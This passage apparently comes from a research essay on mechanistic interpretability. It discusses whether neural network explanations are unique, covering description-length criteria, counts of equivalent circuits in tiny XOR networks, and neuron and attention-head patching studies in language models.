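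The descriptions differ in what they predict for new inputs. If we have never seen a heavy foreign parcel, a list of the three cases we have seen doesn't include its price. The two-feature description predicts 17, because it matches the calculation. So if we want to know how the network will behave on unfamiliar inputs, we can't choose the parts for convenience alone, because some descriptions give wrong answers or none.

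A small network trained on modular addition shows both sides of this. Researchers first described its MLP layer as multiplying sines and cosines. A later hypothesis was that it did this by approximating two squares and subtracting them, since

$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2}{4} - \frac{(x-y)^2}{4}$$

Closer study found that the layer approximates a trigonometric integral instead. Multiplication is still a good description of what the layer computes, but the two accounts of how it multiplies were incompatible, and the earlier one was wrong.

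Ayonrinde and Jaburi also think there are facts about a network that an explanation can get right or wrong. They claim that each network has a unique "ur-explanation", which explains its behaviour in terms of its learned internal structures. An explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's, layer by layer. They also think the best explanation varies, which is compatible with a unique ur-explanation because people can need different simplifications of the same computation. Their account leaves open whether any of those simplifications is the correct way to divide the network into parts.

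### The shortest accurate description

Minimum description length offers a way to choose without deciding in advance what the parts are. We write down an explanation, then write down the data with the help of that explanation, and prefer whichever explanation gives the smallest total:

$$L(\text{explanation}) + L(\text{data given the explanation})$$

Suppose each activation represents one of eight colours and one of eight shapes, in every combination equally often. A dictionary with separate entries for colours and shapes has 16 entries. Naming the colour takes 3 bits and naming the shape takes another 3. A dictionary of combinations, such as "blue square", has 64 entries, and naming one takes 6 bits. If each dictionary entry takes 100 bits to write down, the lengths for 1,000 inputs are:

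| Dictionary | Entries | Inputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours and shapes | 1,600 bits | 6,000 bits | 7,600 bits |
| Combinations | 6,400 bits | 6,000 bits | 12,400 bits |

A sparsity penalty would favour the combinations, but description length favours separate colours and shapes, which seems a better account of this data.

But if each colour always came with its own shape, eight combinations would be enough. The total would fall to 3,800 bits, and the combinations would give the shorter description even if the network used separate weights for colour and shape. So we also have to decide what to describe. Bushnaq and colleagues note that sparse dictionaries shorten the description of a network's activations, while their own method shortens the description of the weights in use. Their ultimate aim is a short description of the computation, including what happens at the nonlinearities,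 and they treat the description length of the weights as only a proxy for that.

A deeper problem is that the length of a description depends on its language. Suppose one layer computes $x_1 x_2$ and another computes $(x_1 + x_2)^2$. If the basic terms of the language are products of two inputs, the first layer needs one term and the second needs three: $x_1^2$, $2x_1x_2$ and $x_2^2$. If the basic terms are squares of weighted sums, the first layer needs two terms and the second needs one. Both languages describe both layers exactly, but the first layer is simpler in the language of products and the second is simpler in the language of squares. Decomposing a bilinear layer into eigenvectors describes it in terms of squares, so a single multiplication is split into two parts.

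Switching between general-purpose programming languages can change which of two explanations is shorter. The switch adds at most a fixed number of bits to either one, however much data there is, because any such language can run a translator for any other. But that number may be larger than the difference in length between the explanations. If they take 10,000 and 10,400 bits in one language and the translator takes 2,000, their order could reverse in the other. More data wouldn't help if both explanations describe the data equally well.

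A short description can also be useless to a person. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of a zip file, which is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. They therefore count only compressions that help someone understand, so the answer again depends on the reader.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network's explanation is unique by training networks small enough to search for nearly every explanation. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

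They searched in two ways. For the circuit-first search, they ran every possible sub-network with all the other neurons and connections removed, and kept those that still gave the right answers. They then looked for ways to read each remaining neuron as a logic gate. For example, a neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ outputs 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four possible inputs. If we count 1 and 2 as "true", the neuron is an OR gate, and if we count only 2, it is an AND gate. A reading counted only if each gate's value followed from the values of the gates before it.

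The algorithm-first search began with a formula for XOR, such as "either input, but not both", and looked for neurons that could implement each step. A match was perfect if changing the neurons always had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding step in the formula.

The researchers found 85 circuits that worked perfectly, with an average of about 536 consistent readings each, for a total of 45,543. The other search tried only two formulas and found 159 perfect matches, with some for both formulas. Across many networks trained on single logic gates, the typical number of explanations rose steeply with size:

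| Neurons per hidden layer | Circuit-first (median) | Algorithm-first (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one algorithm match. The circuit counts are lower bounds, because in these larger experiments the researchers searched only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

These numbers make it hard to argue that the usual tests pick out a single explanation, but they overstate how many truly different explanations there are. The circuit search doesn't require circuits to be as small as possible, so it counts a working circuit and the same circuit with a harmless extra connection as two.

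The test of a circuit is also lenient. Imagine a network that computes XOR in two ways and averages the results:

$$y = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)\big]$$

The network outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. Each half of the network outputs 0.5 where the full network outputs 1, so if we ask for the exact output, we need both halves, and the correct explanation is that the network uses both methods. If we instead count anything above 0.25 as "true", either half gives all the right answers alone, and there seem to be two rival explanations.

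Méloux and colleagues recommend stricter tests of this general kind, in which researchers have to account for all of a network's internal states and justify anything they leave out. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) objects that the formal version of this requirement is all-or-nothing, which makes it hard to compare explanations that are only partly right, as almost all explanations of language models are. Méloux and colleagues also report that simplicity could not single out one explanation in the small networks.

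The implications for large models are unclear. Larger networks had more explanations, but networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer, at least up to four gates. Language models are much larger and perform many more tasks, so the first trend would give them more explanations and the second would give them fewer. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 working circuits in a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, but they searched only its last few layers, which they had made three neurons wide. The experiment shows that a realistic input doesn't remove the problem, but it provides little evidence about whether scale does.

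We may not need a unique explanation of a network. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. If several explanations of a network all let us predict and control it, perhaps we can use whichever is most convenient.

### Alternatives in language models

Yavuz (2026, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*) asked a similar question about three language models with between 1 and 2 billion parameters. The test questions required two steps, such as going from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to its capital, Paris. For each question, Yavuz picked 12 neurons and gave them the values they had on a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate step. This made the model give "France" a higher probability than "Paris", or the equivalent, in 28 of 32 cases. Changing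 12 random neurons never had this effect.

Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had only a weak preference for the right answer, but in only 4 of the 13 where its preference was strong. (Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the data.)

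The neurons' effects roughly added up, and addition alone would produce this pattern, so it doesn't show that the models contain rival mechanisms. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the preference for "Paris" by 0.45. If the preference starts at 2, any five neurons can reverse it, so there are many pairs of groups that share no neurons. If it starts at 4 and the neurons' effects stay the same, reversing it takes nine neurons, and any two groups of nine overlap.

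Which parts an experiment finds also depends on the kind of intervention. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) summarises earlier findings that removing interchangeable parts one at a time misses them, while restoring them one at a time in a corrupted run finds all of them. For parts that only work together, removing them one at a time finds them all, and restoring them one at a time misses them. The same review notes that small changes in training can lead networks to learn different algorithms for modular addition, and that one network sometimes contains several imperfect copies of an algorithm. An explanation of one network may therefore be wrong for another that behaves identically.

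In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much such networks differ. They looked for the smallest set of parts for which copying in the activations from another input usually changes the output to match that input. Thirty recurrent networks all learned a task perfectly, but the smallest set had two neurons in ten of them, three in nineteen and four in one. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, GPT-2 Small needed three attention heads, while five models with the same architecture, trained from different random seeds, needed two each.

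In each of those five models, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads was enough. So the answer can be unique once researchers have fixed the kind of part, the intervention and the required success rate. But it also depends on those choices. When the required success rate was 95%, some of the five models needed three heads instead of two. In one model, the number went from two to three and back during the second half of training, while accuracy stayed about the same.

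He and colleagues therefore test narrow claims, such as "at most two heads are enough at this success rate", and calculate how many interventions they need to establish them. In seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, they established 220 of the 223 claims they tested. Such a claim is either true or false even if the network has no single correct decomposition, but researchers must first choose attention heads as the parts to test.
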